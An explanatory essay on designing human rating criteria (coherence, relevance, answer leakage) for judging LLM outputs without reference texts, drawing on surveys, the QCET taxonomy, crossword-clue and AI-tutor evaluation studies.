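# Designing human rating scales for judging LLM outputs when no reference corpus exists

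## Judging generated text when there is nothing to compare it with

In human evaluation of generated text, people read and grade what a computer program has written. These programs are now mostly large language models (LLMs), which write summaries, translations, stories, tutoring replies and quiz hints. For some of these tasks, researchers can easily test a model by comparing its output with a text that people already accept as good. Where no such text exists, they have to define what "good" means, write a scale, find people to apply it, and work out what conclusions the ratings can support.

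A reference text is one that people accept as a good answer to the input the model was given. A reference corpus is a collection of these texts, with at least one for every input in a test. In translation, for instance, it might hold a thousand sentences, each with a professional translation. Evaluation is reference-based if it uses reference texts and reference-free if it doesn't. Reference-free evaluation can use human ratings or automatic scores computed from only the input and output.

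Most reference-based scores count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the output shares with the reference. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) describes the three most common scores. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and penalizes very short outputs. ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. METEOR combines precision and recall, and lowers the score when matching words appear in a different order.

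Scoring a hint by how many of its words appear in a reference can rank a false hint above a good one. In a made-up example, the question is which planet has the shortest year, and the answer is Mercury. The reference is a teacher's hint, "It is the planet closest to the Sun." One program writes "It is the planet farthest from the Sun," and another writes "Its name is also that of a liquid metal." Six of the eight words in the first hint appear in the reference, compared with one of the nine in the second, so the false hint scores 75% and the good one 11%.

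Becker and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the data. Most datasets supply a single reference, so a valid output that is worded differently scores low. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews work from 1981 to 2024 and finds that this complaint is long-standing, as are concerns that references contain errors and sometimes treat ambiguous cases as if they had one right answer. Practice has changed little, however. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, and BLEU and ROUGE remained in common use even as the tasks became more open-ended.

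### Why some tasks have no references

Sometimes there is nothing to compare generated text with because the task is new. Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, had two models write puzzles like those in school linguistics competitions, where the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They found no standard procedure for judging such puzzles and very few people qualified to do it. They gave three accomplished competitors five puzzles each, two from a real competition and three written by the models.

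Researchers working in a language with little digital text may also have no collection of good texts for comparison, but they can still find speakers. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), native speakers rated 810 generated texts in their language on a five-point scale for fluency, which a fluent reader can judge without a reference text.

The third reason is that many different outputs may be equally good, which would be true even with unlimited money and experts. Jangra and Muresan (2025) point out in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* that a factual question has a well-defined answer, while the space of effective hints to it is open. For the *WikiHint* dataset (Mozafari, Gerhold and Jatowt, 2024), paid workers wrote five hints to each question from a Wikipedia article, and 5,000 hints to 1,000 questions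 remained after checking. But if five different hints to one question all pass, similarity to any one of them is a poor measure of a sixth. The dataset was also expensive to make, since reviewers rejected 1,788 of the 2,788 submissions, and it does not help a teacher whose questions are not in it.

Comparison can still make sense for hints when the task is narrow enough. *HintMiner* (2026) extracts hints from question-and-answer posts on the web and scores them against "gold" hints with BLEU and ROUGE. This is reasonable because the system is supposed to recover something close to a known text, a target that doesn't exist when a program is free to invent its hints.

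### An early case: cryptic crossword clues

In *Can we evaluate the quality of generated text?* (2008), Hardcastle and Scott ran into nearly all of these difficulties as they tried several evaluation methods in turn on ENIGMA, a program that wrote cryptic crossword clues. Such a clue reads like a short piece of ordinary English but encodes a word puzzle with a single solution.

Comparing ENIGMA's clues with a reference could not show how good they were, because two good clues for the same word may have little wording in common. For the solution DAINTILY, a well-known compiler had published "Char holds messy tin delicately". Here "char" means a daily, or cleaner, and DAILY contains INT, an anagram of "tin". ENIGMA produced "Char holds battered tin delicately", which differs by one word. One of the two researchers, who had once set crosswords for a student newspaper, wrote a third clue, "Carefully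 load molten tin into magazine". It shares only "tin" with the published clue but is no worse for that. If this third clue had been the reference, the same ENIGMA clue would have scored close to zero.

Automatic metrics gave results that were hard to interpret. A check of several thousand clues found no invalid puzzles, but it relied on the same rules as the generator, so it could reveal errors in the code but not in the rules. An independent parser, a program that labels each word's grammatical role, was used to check grammar. Its labels agreed with ENIGMA's for 34% of the clues, and for only 3% with ENIGMA's language constraints switched off, so the constraints had an effect. But the parser also made at least one mistake in 66% of a hand-labelled sample of clues. This put the best attainable score at about 34%, yet clues from a newspaper scored 46%. The parser was too inaccurate to show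 whether a mismatch came from a bad clue or a parsing error.

The next evaluation gave Crossword Maestro, a commercial solving program, 30 of ENIGMA's clues and 30 newspaper clues for the same words. It ranked the right solution first for 17 clues in each set. These equal scores don't establish that the clues were equally good, because the program did better on easier clues. It solved 12 of 15 newspaper clues from the Sun, whose crossword beginners can manage, but 5 of 15 from the Independent, whose crossword is hard. The task also didn't measure how the clue read as English, which matters a great deal in a cryptic clue.

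Seven experts then reviewed a selection of the clues. Their comments helped the developers more than any other feedback, but they were the least useful as a measurement because some experts praised as models the same clues that others dismissed. The reviews also could not be aggregated, since one expert sent a few general remarks while another went through every clue.

Hardcastle and Scott preferred a fifth method, modelled on the Turing test. More than 60 people saw 30 pairs of clues, each pair for the same word, and picked the clue they thought a human had written. They were right 72% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Raters have to choose, and the test needs no definition of quality. However, it requires a human-written text for every item, and a reader may recognize the machine's clue by a mannerism without thinking it any worse. The result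 also depends on how good the human clues were, and the study had no control pairs in which both clues came from people or both from the program.

Their argument for it includes a real objection to rating scales. They hold that text quality is more than the sum of separate features, so scores for grammar, validity and the rest need not add up to an overall judgement of the clue. This is a good reason not to total such scores and call the sum "quality", but a weaker reason not to collect them. A developer who wants to repair a system needs to know what is wrong with its output, and researchers can also ask raters for an overall judgement.

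### No reference, no correct answer, no standard

Having no reference text is different from having no right answer, and neither makes quality purely a matter of taste. A hint to a factual question may have no reference hint, but the question has a known answer, Mercury in the case above. Existing short stories could serve as references for a new one, even though a short story has no correct answer. Criteria can still be set beforehand. For example, a hint should be true, should be relevant to the question and should not give away the answer.

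With a standard for rejecting bad puzzles, people can find faults in a generated linguistics puzzle without a model puzzle to compare it with. Majmudar and Filatova borrowed three grounds for rejection from Alfred Zhurinsky, one of the founders of linguistics puzzle competitions. One is that the sheet doesn't give enough information to solve the puzzle. A generated puzzle about Greek had this defect, and the three competitors averaged 6.6% on it, against 100% on both real competition puzzles. Cryptic clues are harder to judge because experts disagree about the standard itself.

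Researchers can show raters a known answer and use a program to search each hint for it. If there is no standard for judging the text, they have to write one before rating begins.

### The parts of a rating study

In a hypothetical study, two programs, System 1 and System 2, each write one hint for each of 30 factual questions. Rater A and Rater B both read all 60 hints and place each hint in one of three categories on every criterion.

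The item is what a rater judges at one time, in this study a single hint shown with its question. A criterion is one aspect of quality. The criteria in this study are coherence, relevance and answer leakage, which is the degree to which a hint gives the answer away. Researchers define coherence and relevance in quite different ways, so the study has to give its own definitions. The scale is the set of categories the rater can choose from. It is ordinal, meaning that the categories have an order but the distances between them are unknown, so "good" is above "fair" by an unknown amount. The raters may be experts, students, paid strangers or the researchers themselves. Aggregation is the step from single ratings to a statement about the systems. Two raters judging 60 hints on three criteria produce 360 ratings, and the researcher must decide what to do when raters A and B differ and how to summarize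 the 30 hints per system. Both systems answer the same questions, so a hard question affects both equally.

*HintEval* (2025), by Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues, had 20 people rate 2,214 generated hints from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including relevance and answer leakage. It also used the ratings to test automatic reference-free scores for the same criteria. The rank correlation between score and human rating, which is 1 when both put the hints in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.41 for readability to 0.61 for how far a hint narrows down the possible answers. Scores with correlations in this range are somewhat useful for sorting thousands of hints but a weak basis for choosing between two similar systems.

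Some researchers replace human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs. Yang and colleagues found that 46% of the papers from 2025 used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% checked the judge against people. In such checks, judges' scores correlate moderately with human ratings of overall quality but much less on single criteria, with median correlations near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) notes that LLM judges are most appealing where expert raters are scarce, but their verdicts are least consistent in those settings. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested judges on Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Their scores for language quality had no significant correlation with native speakers'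 scores (0.16), and the judges and speakers ranked one pair of models in opposite orders. Those judges were small models trained mainly on Russian and English, so a stronger one might well do better. But the only way to find out is to compare it with human ratings on the same task, so researchers still need to collect those ratings first for at least a sample of the items.

### How researchers run such studies now

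For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which included human evaluation of free-form generated text. The papers used the following forms of judgement, with shares that add up to more than 100% because some papers used several.

| Form of judgement | What a rater would do with the hints | Share of papers |
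|---|---|---|
| Binary | Answer yes or no, for instance to "Does this give the answer away?" | 26% |
| Pairwise comparison | Choose between two hints to the same question | 22% |
| Likert scale | Pick one of several ordered categories with verbal labels | 22% |
| Numeric scale | Give a number, with no words attached to it | 21% |
| Categorisation | Assign a type, such as a kind of error | 13% |
| Ranking | Put several hints in order | 3% |

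The invented study belongs with the Likert scales, since each of its three categories has a description in words.

Among the papers that gave these figures, the median study had 3 raters and 170 items, and the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040; 23% of papers left out the number of raters and 15% the number of items. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The median of 170 therefore reflects custom, and the fact that the invented study's 60 hints are not unusual doesn't justify using that number.

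Only about half the papers included the guidelines given to raters, and about half gave any reason for their choice of criteria. Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported how much the raters agreed. About 30% explained how they handled disagreements, most often by majority vote, which cannot settle a disagreement between two raters. Only 9% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval, without which a reader cannot tell whether one system's lead is due to chance. Mei and colleagues also saw no clear improvement in the papers that used human ratings to check an LLM judge, where a weak human study makes the check unreliable too.

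These figures understate the gaps because Mei and colleagues gave a paper credit for any mention of an item on their list, without asking whether the information was sufficient. On five test papers, their coders matched the lead researchers on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, so a difference of a few points between two of these percentages means little.

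## What coherence and relevance mean as criteria

Two studies that report "coherence" scores may have asked their raters different questions. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers with human evaluations, published between 2000 and 2019 in the field's two specialist conference series. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single aspects of quality and used 204 names for those aspects. Grouping the evaluations by what raters seemed to have judged left 71 distinct criteria.

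The grouping involved a lot of guesswork. Of the 478 evaluations, 98 did not name the criterion, 279 did not define it, and 311 did not give the question that raters answered. In a trial on ten papers, nine of the researchers independently recorded which criteria each paper had measured. Their agreement was 0.12, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and the five who agreed most with each other reached only 0.25. The researchers improved their guidelines afterwards, but the figure of 71 still depends on one team's interpretation of incomplete reports.

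"Coherence" is one of the most inconsistently used terms. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, surveyed 105 chatbot papers and found that about half the uses of "coherence" meant relevance, consistency or keeping to the context. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, list seven definitions, including whether a poem has a thematic structure, whether a question fits the questions before it, whether a sentence means anything, and how grammatical and fluent a conversation is. Different terms can also refer to the same criterion. "Dialogue efficiency", "usefulness", "task completion" and "productivity" were all used for how useful a text is for completing a task.

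The problem remains. In *C³TG* (2025), raters judged "contextual coherence" as part of fluency, and "relevance" meant whether a text had the attributes the program was told to give it. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) notes that similar concerns persist across tasks. This affects any figure that pools studies by the name of a criterion. Yang and colleagues kept each paper's own term where they could, changing only details such as capital letters, so a total or average for "coherence" in their analysis may combine several criteria.

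### Three questions that identify a criterion

Belz and colleagues proposed in 2020 that three questions should settle whether two evaluations measured the same kind of thing.

Criteria differ first in the type of quality raters judge, which can be "correctness", "goodness" or a "feature". For a correctness criterion, such as spelling, a text is perfect when it has no errors. Goodness criteria, such as fluency, have no such endpoint. A reader can say which of two texts is more fluent, but even a text without faults might be made more fluent. A feature is a property that may be welcome or unwelcome depending on the purpose. Humour is one example. The difficulty of a hint is another, since a teacher may want easy hints for one class and hard ones for another.

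Next, the designer asks whether raters judge the form of the text, its content, or both. Grammar concerns only form, because a nonsensical sentence can be grammatical.

Raters may judge a text in its own right, against the input that the program received, or against something outside both, such as a body of knowledge or a person trying to do a task. The basis for comparison determines what raters need to see. They need to see the question to rate the relevance of a hint, but they can judge whether a poem has a theme by reading only the poem.

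Each question has three possible answers, which gives 27 groups, and the four definitions of coherence described above fall into different groups. Thematic structure in a poem is goodness of content, judged in its own right. Whether a question fits the earlier questions is also goodness of content, but judged relative to something outside the text. Whether a sentence has a meaning is correctness of content, while grammar is correctness of form and fluency is goodness of form. If a study improves one of these kinds of "coherence", that is no reason to expect the others to improve.

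### The QCET taxonomy

The 27 groups are too coarse to replace definitions. Coherence and informativeness, for instance, fall into the same group, goodness of content judged in its own right. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) therefore arranges 111 criteria in a tree and gives each one a standard name and definition.

The taxonomy started with the 71 criteria from the survey of 165 papers. Filling apparent gaps in the tree with criteria that published evaluations had used brought the number to 92. Two further surveys, each of 60 randomly chosen papers from a leading computational linguistics conference in 2022–2024, found 455 uses of criteria and raised the total to 111. Nearly all of these last additions came from automatic metrics, which is fair evidence that the tree already covered most of what researchers ask people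 to judge. This doesn't show whether they ask the right things, because the taxonomy records existing practice and, where possible, keeps the most common name for each criterion.

The top level of the tree classifies criteria by what raters compare the output with. It has four branches, one more than the 2020 scheme, because comparison with reference texts is now a separate branch. A study without reference texts can use the other three. The next two levels specify the type of quality and whether it concerns form, content or both. Each criterion has a code that records its position in the tree. Coherence is QOG-c-3, the third criterion listed under quality of the output in its own right (O), goodness (G) and content (c).

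To choose a criterion, a designer imagines two systems and says what would make one system's output better than the other's. Belz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants short summaries of holiday accommodation. The company wants fewer mistakes. These are countable mistakes of meaning, and checking for them requires the original description, so the designer arrives at correctness of content relative to the input. Two criteria of this kind fit, which are that the summary should add nothing that is missing from the description and that it should not conflict with it. The company also wants summaries to "cover the main selling points". The designer has to split this wish into parts before matching it to criteria, because a summary can satisfy one part and fail another. The summary should include the important points, leave out drawbacks such as a long distance from the city centre,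 and express the points clearly.

The designer then adopts the chosen criterion's definition and sample question, and decides how to collect the judgements. Each criterion comes with one question for comparing texts ("Which of these texts is more...?") and one for rating a single text ("To what degree is this text...?"). Both questions can include an instruction to look only at form or only at meaning.

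Belz and colleagues keep their definitions deliberately minimal. To keep criteria distinct, they avoid using the name of one criterion in the definition of another, so they define a system as better in fluency simply if its output is more fluent. This is enough to identify a criterion in a paper but not to instruct a rater, so the designer still has to explain the term and supply examples.

The wording of the question that raters see also matters more than the label. Novikova and colleagues (2018) reported a score for "naturalness", but they had asked whether a native speaker could have produced the text. Belz and colleagues therefore classify the study under "Native Speaker Likeness". In their view, naturalness depends on the situation. For example, a question about an overdrawn bank account is native English, but it is unnatural in the middle of cooking instructions.

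### Coherence

Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together. In QCET it has two necessary conditions, neither sufficient on its own. The content must come in an order that makes sense, and its elements must be linked, for example by connecting words and by pronouns whose meaning is clear. The 2020 scheme placed coherence under both form and content, on the grounds that either can detract from it, whereas QCET places it under content alone.

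Coherence is easy to confuse with fluency, which is how smoothly a text reads. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) give an example of the difference in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* A three-sentence summary says that Josh wants to buy a tablet, that Brian recommends brands other than Apple, and that Josh will call Brian after work to talk about it. Swapping the first and last sentences makes the summary less coherent, because it now opens with a call about an unexplained "it", but each sentence is as fluent as before. Conversely, "She born in Warsaw, later she move to Paris" is ungrammatical but coherent.

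Consistency with a dialogue is different again, because it concerns how a text fits what came before it. A tutor's explanation of long division may be clear but irrelevant if the pupil asked about triangles. Liang and Li distinguish "local coherence", the connection between a reply and its context, from "global coherence", the logical organisation of a whole dialogue. They conclude that local coherence is the same as relevance and that a rater who sees only one reply can't judge global coherence, so they leave "coherence" out of their recommended criteria. That makes sense for single chatbot replies but would be a poor rule for stories or case descriptions, where the order and connection of the parts matter a great deal.

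A coherent text can also contain a bad argument, such as "Every square has four sides. This shape has four sides. So it is a square." The sentences share a subject and connect clearly, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the shape could be a long rectangle. Even specialists find it hard to separate coherence from logic. One published definition of fluency included whether a question "accords with the correct logic". The inventory of 71 criteria classed that part as coherence, while Belz and colleagues, discussing the same definition, call it "logicality". A designer who cares about valid reasoning, as most would for tutoring replies, should have it rated separately.

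A working definition of coherence can include other criteria. In *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, Lai and Tetreault (2018) had raters place emails, forum posts and reviews of 100 to 300 words in three categories of coherence. They defined a highly coherent text as easy to understand, well organised and free of details that didn't support its main point, and told raters to try to ignore grammar and spelling. That instruction excludes form, but the definition still includes ease of understanding, which is a separate criterion in QCET, and the absence of unnecessary details, which is a kind of relevance to the text's own main point.

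Organisation hardly applies to a one-sentence hint. In the invented study, a hint is coherent if its parts concern the same thing, connect in a way the reader can follow and do not contradict one another. QCET lists freedom from contradiction separately, as "Internal Consistency". Including it under coherence is reasonable here because contradiction is one of the few ways such a short text can be incoherent. Rater A and Rater B see each hint with its question, which they need to judge relevance, so they need instructions to disregard the question when they rate coherence. They must also disregard grammar and whether the hint is true. Most one-sentence hints will probably pass, so the criterion may show little difference between System 1 and System 2.

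### Relevance

A definition of relevance has to specify what the text should be relevant to. The QCET entry "Relevance to Input" covers outputs that are "in a given sense" more relevant to the input, and the designer has to state that sense.

Developers of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages and then writes an answer from them, already separate several such relations. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that scores whether the answer addresses the user's question, whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and whether the useful passages ranked near the top of the search results. An answer can address the question without being supported by the passages, and a single "relevance" score would not show whether the search or the writing had failed.

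A hint can be relevant to at least four things. It is relevant to the question if it concerns the same subject, and to the answer if it applies to the particular person or thing the learner is looking for. If the program wrote the hint from a source, such as an encyclopedia article, it can also be relevant to that source. Finally, it is relevant to the learner's need if it helps someone who doesn't yet know the answer. QCET classifies this last kind as usefulness for a task or information need, which depends on a user as well as the input and output. A rater who already knows the answer can only guess whether a hint would help. To measure this directly, researchers would have to give the hints to learners and see who finds the answer.

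In the invented study, relevance means how far the hint applies to the correct answer and adds to what the question already says. Raters need to see both the question and the answer to judge this. A false hint counts as irrelevant because it doesn't apply to the answer, so a researcher who wants to count false hints separately needs another criterion for truth. High relevance can't be the only aim, because the answer itself would score highest, so the study has a separate criterion for leakage.

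### Three difficult hints

A quick way to test definitions is to try them on texts that succeed in one respect and fail in another. Suppose one of the 30 questions is "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?", whose answer is Marie Curie. The following three hints are invented.

| Hint | Do its parts fit together? | Is it on the question's subject? | Does it apply to the answer? | Does it help the learner? |
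|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in Vienna, and she helped explain how atomic nuclei split." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "She was born in Warsaw, and she never lived outside France." | No | Yes | In part | Perhaps |
| "She won a Nobel Prize." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Vienna hint is coherent, but it describes the physicist Lise Meitner and so leads the learner to the wrong person. A rater who takes relevance to mean "on the subject" would still rate it highly, although it is irrelevant under the study's definition.

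The Warsaw hint contradicts itself, so its coherence is low. Its relevance is harder to judge, because Curie was born in Warsaw but did not spend her whole life in France. Without a rule, Rater A might give credit for the true half while Rater B rejects the whole hint. The instructions could have both raters judge relevance by the part that applies to the answer and count the contradiction only under coherence. Otherwise the contradiction would lower both of Rater B's ratings but only Rater A's coherence rating.

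The Nobel Prize hint is coherent and true of Curie, but it only repeats the question. It would pass if a hint only had to be true of the answer. Hints must also add something to the question, to exclude hints like this one, which a program can produce very easily.

### Overlap and the halo effect

Criteria with distinct definitions may still produce nearly identical ratings. Belz and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers often report correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between apparently very different criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning. This has happened even when researchers had raters judge the criteria separately to keep them distinct.

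One possible cause of the correlation is the halo effect, in which a single impression of a text affects every rating of it. A rater who likes a hint's style may also find it more relevant. Overlapping definitions or a real connection between the qualities would have the same result. If the correlation compares average scores for whole systems, it may be high simply because some systems are better than others at most things. The correlation alone can't distinguish these causes.

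An experiment that changes raters' impression of a text without changing the text gives better evidence. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), judges assessed literary texts labelled as human-written or AI-written, sometimes with the labels swapped. On most criteria, they commented more favourably on texts labelled human-written, especially on voice and naturalness, word choice and sound, and fit with the genre. The labels had less effect on judgements of clarity and coherence. For example, judges criticised the coherence of a text by the French writer Raymond Queneau under both labels, though more harshly when it was labelled AI-written. This suggests that a halo affects some criteria more than others. The effect of the labels is also a good reason to hide from raters which system wrote each hint.

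LLM judges can also confuse criteria. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and found that in most cases its scores for different criteria correlated much more closely than human ratings did. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched human ratings of a different criterion better than human ratings of the same one. To look for the cause, they devised 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one aspect of a text and leave unrelated ones intact, and checked the expected effects with human annotators. GPT-4 also confused criteria in these tests. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current judges, but the method remains useful.

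The same test works on human raters. Before the main study, a designer could take ten good hints and make two altered copies of each, one with a contradiction added and one about the wrong person. If Rater A lowers only the coherence rating for the contradictory copies and only the relevance rating for the wrong-person copies, the two criteria are separate in practice. If both ratings fall every time, the instructions need revision. Rating all 60 hints on one criterion before starting the next may also help, because the rater is then less able to copy a rating just given to the same hint. However, separately collected ratings were still highly correlated, so this doesn't guarantee that raters will keep the criteria separate.

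Some ratings of coherence and relevance overlap by design. In *CURIOUSTOGETHER*, Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) studied groups of LLMs that discuss a task before producing a story or a scientific hypothesis. They told the models in some groups to be curious and ask one another questions. Four graduate students, two per output, judged 160 outputs without knowing which condition had produced them. The students rated "relevance/overall quality" from 1 to 5, taking into account relevance to the input, coherence, specificity and usefulness. They also answered a yes-or-no question about whether each output was coherent, meaning understandable and internally consistent.

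| Task | Condition | Relevance/overall quality (1–5) | Judged coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Curious | 3.35 | 85.0% |
| Stories | Not curious | 2.93 | 87.5% |
| Hypotheses | Curious | 3.60 | 90.0% |
| Hypotheses | Not curious | 2.93 | 70.0% |

For hypotheses, both coherence and the combined rating rose. The rise in the combined rating doesn't show that relevance improved, because better coherence could account for some or all of it. For stories, the combined rating rose by 0.42 while coherence fell by two judgements out of 80, so something other than coherence must have improved. It might have been relevance, specificity or usefulness, but the design gives no way to tell which. A separate rating for relevance would have shown whether relevance improved, and would have required one more judgement per output.

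The combined rating also complicates the comparison with an LLM judge. Borah and colleagues defined relevance more narrowly for the judge, as how well the output fits and responds to the task input. Across 80 outputs, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.755 with the students' combined ratings. This shows that the judge's relevance score tracked the students' general opinion of the outputs, but not that the judge and the students would agree about relevance.

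A criterion is worth keeping if some texts should score differently on it than on the other criteria, and if someone would act on the difference. Coherence and relevance pass this test in the invented study because the Vienna and Warsaw hints should score differently on the two criteria, and a developer would repair the two faults differently. If a trial run shows that raters can't separate two criteria even after clearer instructions, and no decision depends on the distinction, it is better to merge them. The designer should decide this before the main ratings come in, because anyone deciding afterwards can see which system each choice favours.

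Liang and Li found overall quality used as a criterion in 40 of the 105 papers they examined, and they advise against it because it is vague and overlaps with every other criterion. Hardcastle and Scott's argument that text quality is more than the sum of its features supports including it. A study can reasonably include an overall judgement if it is labelled as overall, rather than given the name of a separate criterion, and reported beside the separate criteria.

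### Standard and local definitions

Many researchers prefer to write their own definitions, and they have a case, since a coherent email need not resemble a coherent product review. Lai and Tetreault told their expert raters to consider whether each text was coherent "for its domain". They also recruited new untrained raters for each type of text so that rambling forum posts wouldn't make business emails look good by comparison. A standard definition broad enough for every task may be too vague to guide a rater on any of them. A standard made for one task can also suit another badly, as Liang and Li's own standard set shows by omitting coherence. In 2020, even Belz and colleagues thought a common set of names was unrealistic because researchers were so used to tailoring their methods.

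A designer can write a definition that suits the task and still allow comparison with other studies by reporting which standard criterion it corresponds to. The researchers who surveyed twenty years of papers agreed so poorly partly because they had to infer what others had meant, often without a definition or a question to go on. A designer can spare readers this guesswork by recording the intended meaning in a sentence.

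This sentence can't replace the definition. Belz and colleagues illustrate "Relevance to Input" with a study of counselling dialogues, where raters judged whether a response was on topic and relevant to the conversation so far. A hint that describes the wrong person could satisfy that definition but fail the one in the invented study. "Relevant" can therefore have different meanings in two evaluations that share a standard criterion, so readers also need each study's own wording and the question its raters answered.

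In the invented study, coherence corresponds to two QCET criteria, Coherence and Internal Consistency. How relevance is classified depends on what System 1 and System 2 receive. If they get the answer along with each question, relevance is a form of Relevance to Input. If they get only the question, relevance belongs in the branch for external comparisons, because the answer lies outside both the input and the output.

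## Answer leakage as a criterion

Answer leakage is the degree to which a text meant to help someone find an answer gives that answer away. If the question is which planet has the shortest year, the hint "The answer is Mercury" leaks completely and "It has no moons" doesn't leak at all. The criterion also applies to puzzle clues, tutoring replies and questions that contain their own answer, such as "In which city is the Vienna State Opera?"

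Machine learning researchers also use "leakage", or "contamination", to mean that test questions, often with their answers, have ended up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the answers, so the test overstates its ability. Answer leakage, in contrast, concerns what the model's output reveals to a reader. A model that saw the Mercury question in training can still write a hint that doesn't give away the answer. Developers even supply the answer on purpose, because models generally write better hints when they have it, as Mozafari and colleagues found with WikiHint.

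Unlike coherence and relevance, leakage is better when it is lower, so a rater working quickly may mark a good hint at the wrong end of the scale. Raters also need to know the answer to judge leakage, which they don't need for coherence. A single serious leak can also matter more than the average. If one hint in a 30-question quiz gives away the answer, that question is spoiled even if the other 29 hints reveal nothing, while one clumsily worded hint does little harm.

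### How researchers have labelled it

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) made leakage a separate criterion in its benchmark, MRBench. The benchmark has 192 unfinished tutoring conversations in which a student has just made a mistake in mathematics or become confused. Seven LLMs and human tutors wrote 1,596 replies to continue these conversations, and people rated the replies on eight criteria. For "revealing of the answer", raters answered the question "Does the tutor reveal the final answer (whether correct or not)?" with "Yes (and the revealed answer is correct)", "Yes (but the revealed answer is incorrect)" or "No", which was the desired label.

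These three labels have no natural order because they combine two questions, whether the tutor reveals an answer and whether that answer is correct. Counting wrong answers as leakage makes sense for a tutor, since a student who receives any final answer has less reason to keep working. Because wrong answers have their own label, an analyst can still count only the correct ones.

The four raters had postgraduate degrees in computer science and went through training and a quiz, but did not need teaching experience. Two of them independently rated the replies in 40 of the conversations. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.71 across all eight criteria. Maurya and colleagues give no separate figures for each criterion, so we don't know how well the two raters agreed about leakage. They probably agreed more on whether a reply contains the final answer than on whether it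 sounds human.

GPT-4 revealed the answer in 47% of its replies, compared with 9% for expert human tutors and 5% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Its rate was 74% in the 60 conversations about elementary arithmetic and 34% in the 132 about longer word problems. If a pupil gets 5 × 6 wrong, a tutor can say little more helpful than "try again" without saying "30". Leakage rates are therefore comparable only between systems that work on the same questions, as System 1 and System 2 do in the invented study.

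A later competition, described in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025), used the same kind of data but dropped the separate criterion for answer leakage. More than 50 teams built programs to predict human ratings of tutoring replies on the four criteria that were kept: whether the reply identifies the mistake, locates it, provides guidance and makes the next step clear. Leakage is mentioned only in the description of guidance, according to which a good tutor ideally doesn't reveal the answer immediately. This is a poor substitute for a separate criterion, as the MRBench ratings show. A reply there got a "Yes" for guidance if the guidance was correct and relevant to the mistake. GPT-4 got a "Yes" for 76% of its replies and revealed the answer in 47%, so at least 23% of its replies did both.

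Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, adapted the MRBench rubric to feedback on 10,235 submissions in an introductory programming course. They kept its three labels for leakage, so a revealed answer counted whether or not it was correct, and had GPT-4.1 assign them. GPT-4.1 found that one AI tutor revealed the answer in 6% of its messages and a later version in 0.35%. Two people labelled 20 interactions to check GPT-4.1's labels. Averaged over the criteria, their kappa was 0.76 with each other, and 0.65 and 0.44 with GPT-4.1. But at these leakage rates, 20 interactions should include about one revealed answer at most, so the check gives almost no information about whether GPT-4.1 can recognise one.

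*Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors with Large Language Model Tutors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024) combines leakage and usefulness in one yes-or-no question. Teachers judged whether a reply gave the student actionable steps towards correcting the mistake "without giving away the full answer", and were told to answer "No" if it just revealed the full solution. A "No" can therefore mean either that the reply gave everything away or that it gave the student nothing to work with, faults that a developer would have to fix in opposite ways.

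Their wording also leaves it unclear whether a partial leak counts as giving away the answer. In one of their problems, a cook serves 14 breakfasts, each with two eggs and twice as many bacon strips as eggs, and the student has to find the total number of strips. The student counted six strips per plate instead of four. One generated reply gave the correct figure of four and asked for a new total, which made the only correction needed but left the student to multiply 14 by 4. Another reply ended with the answer, 56, and clearly fails. On the nine conversations that at least two teachers rated, kappa for this question was 0.13, barely above chance. Combining two judgements in one question may have lowered agreement, although the teachers also agreed poorly on the other two questions (0.21 and 0.25).

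Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, used a yes-or-no label for answer leakage. Two people labelled 30 tutor replies, and the researchers revised the instructions for an LLM judge until its labels agreed well with theirs (average kappa 0.81). The kappa measures the judge's agreement with the two people, not their agreement with each other.

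### What automatic scores miss

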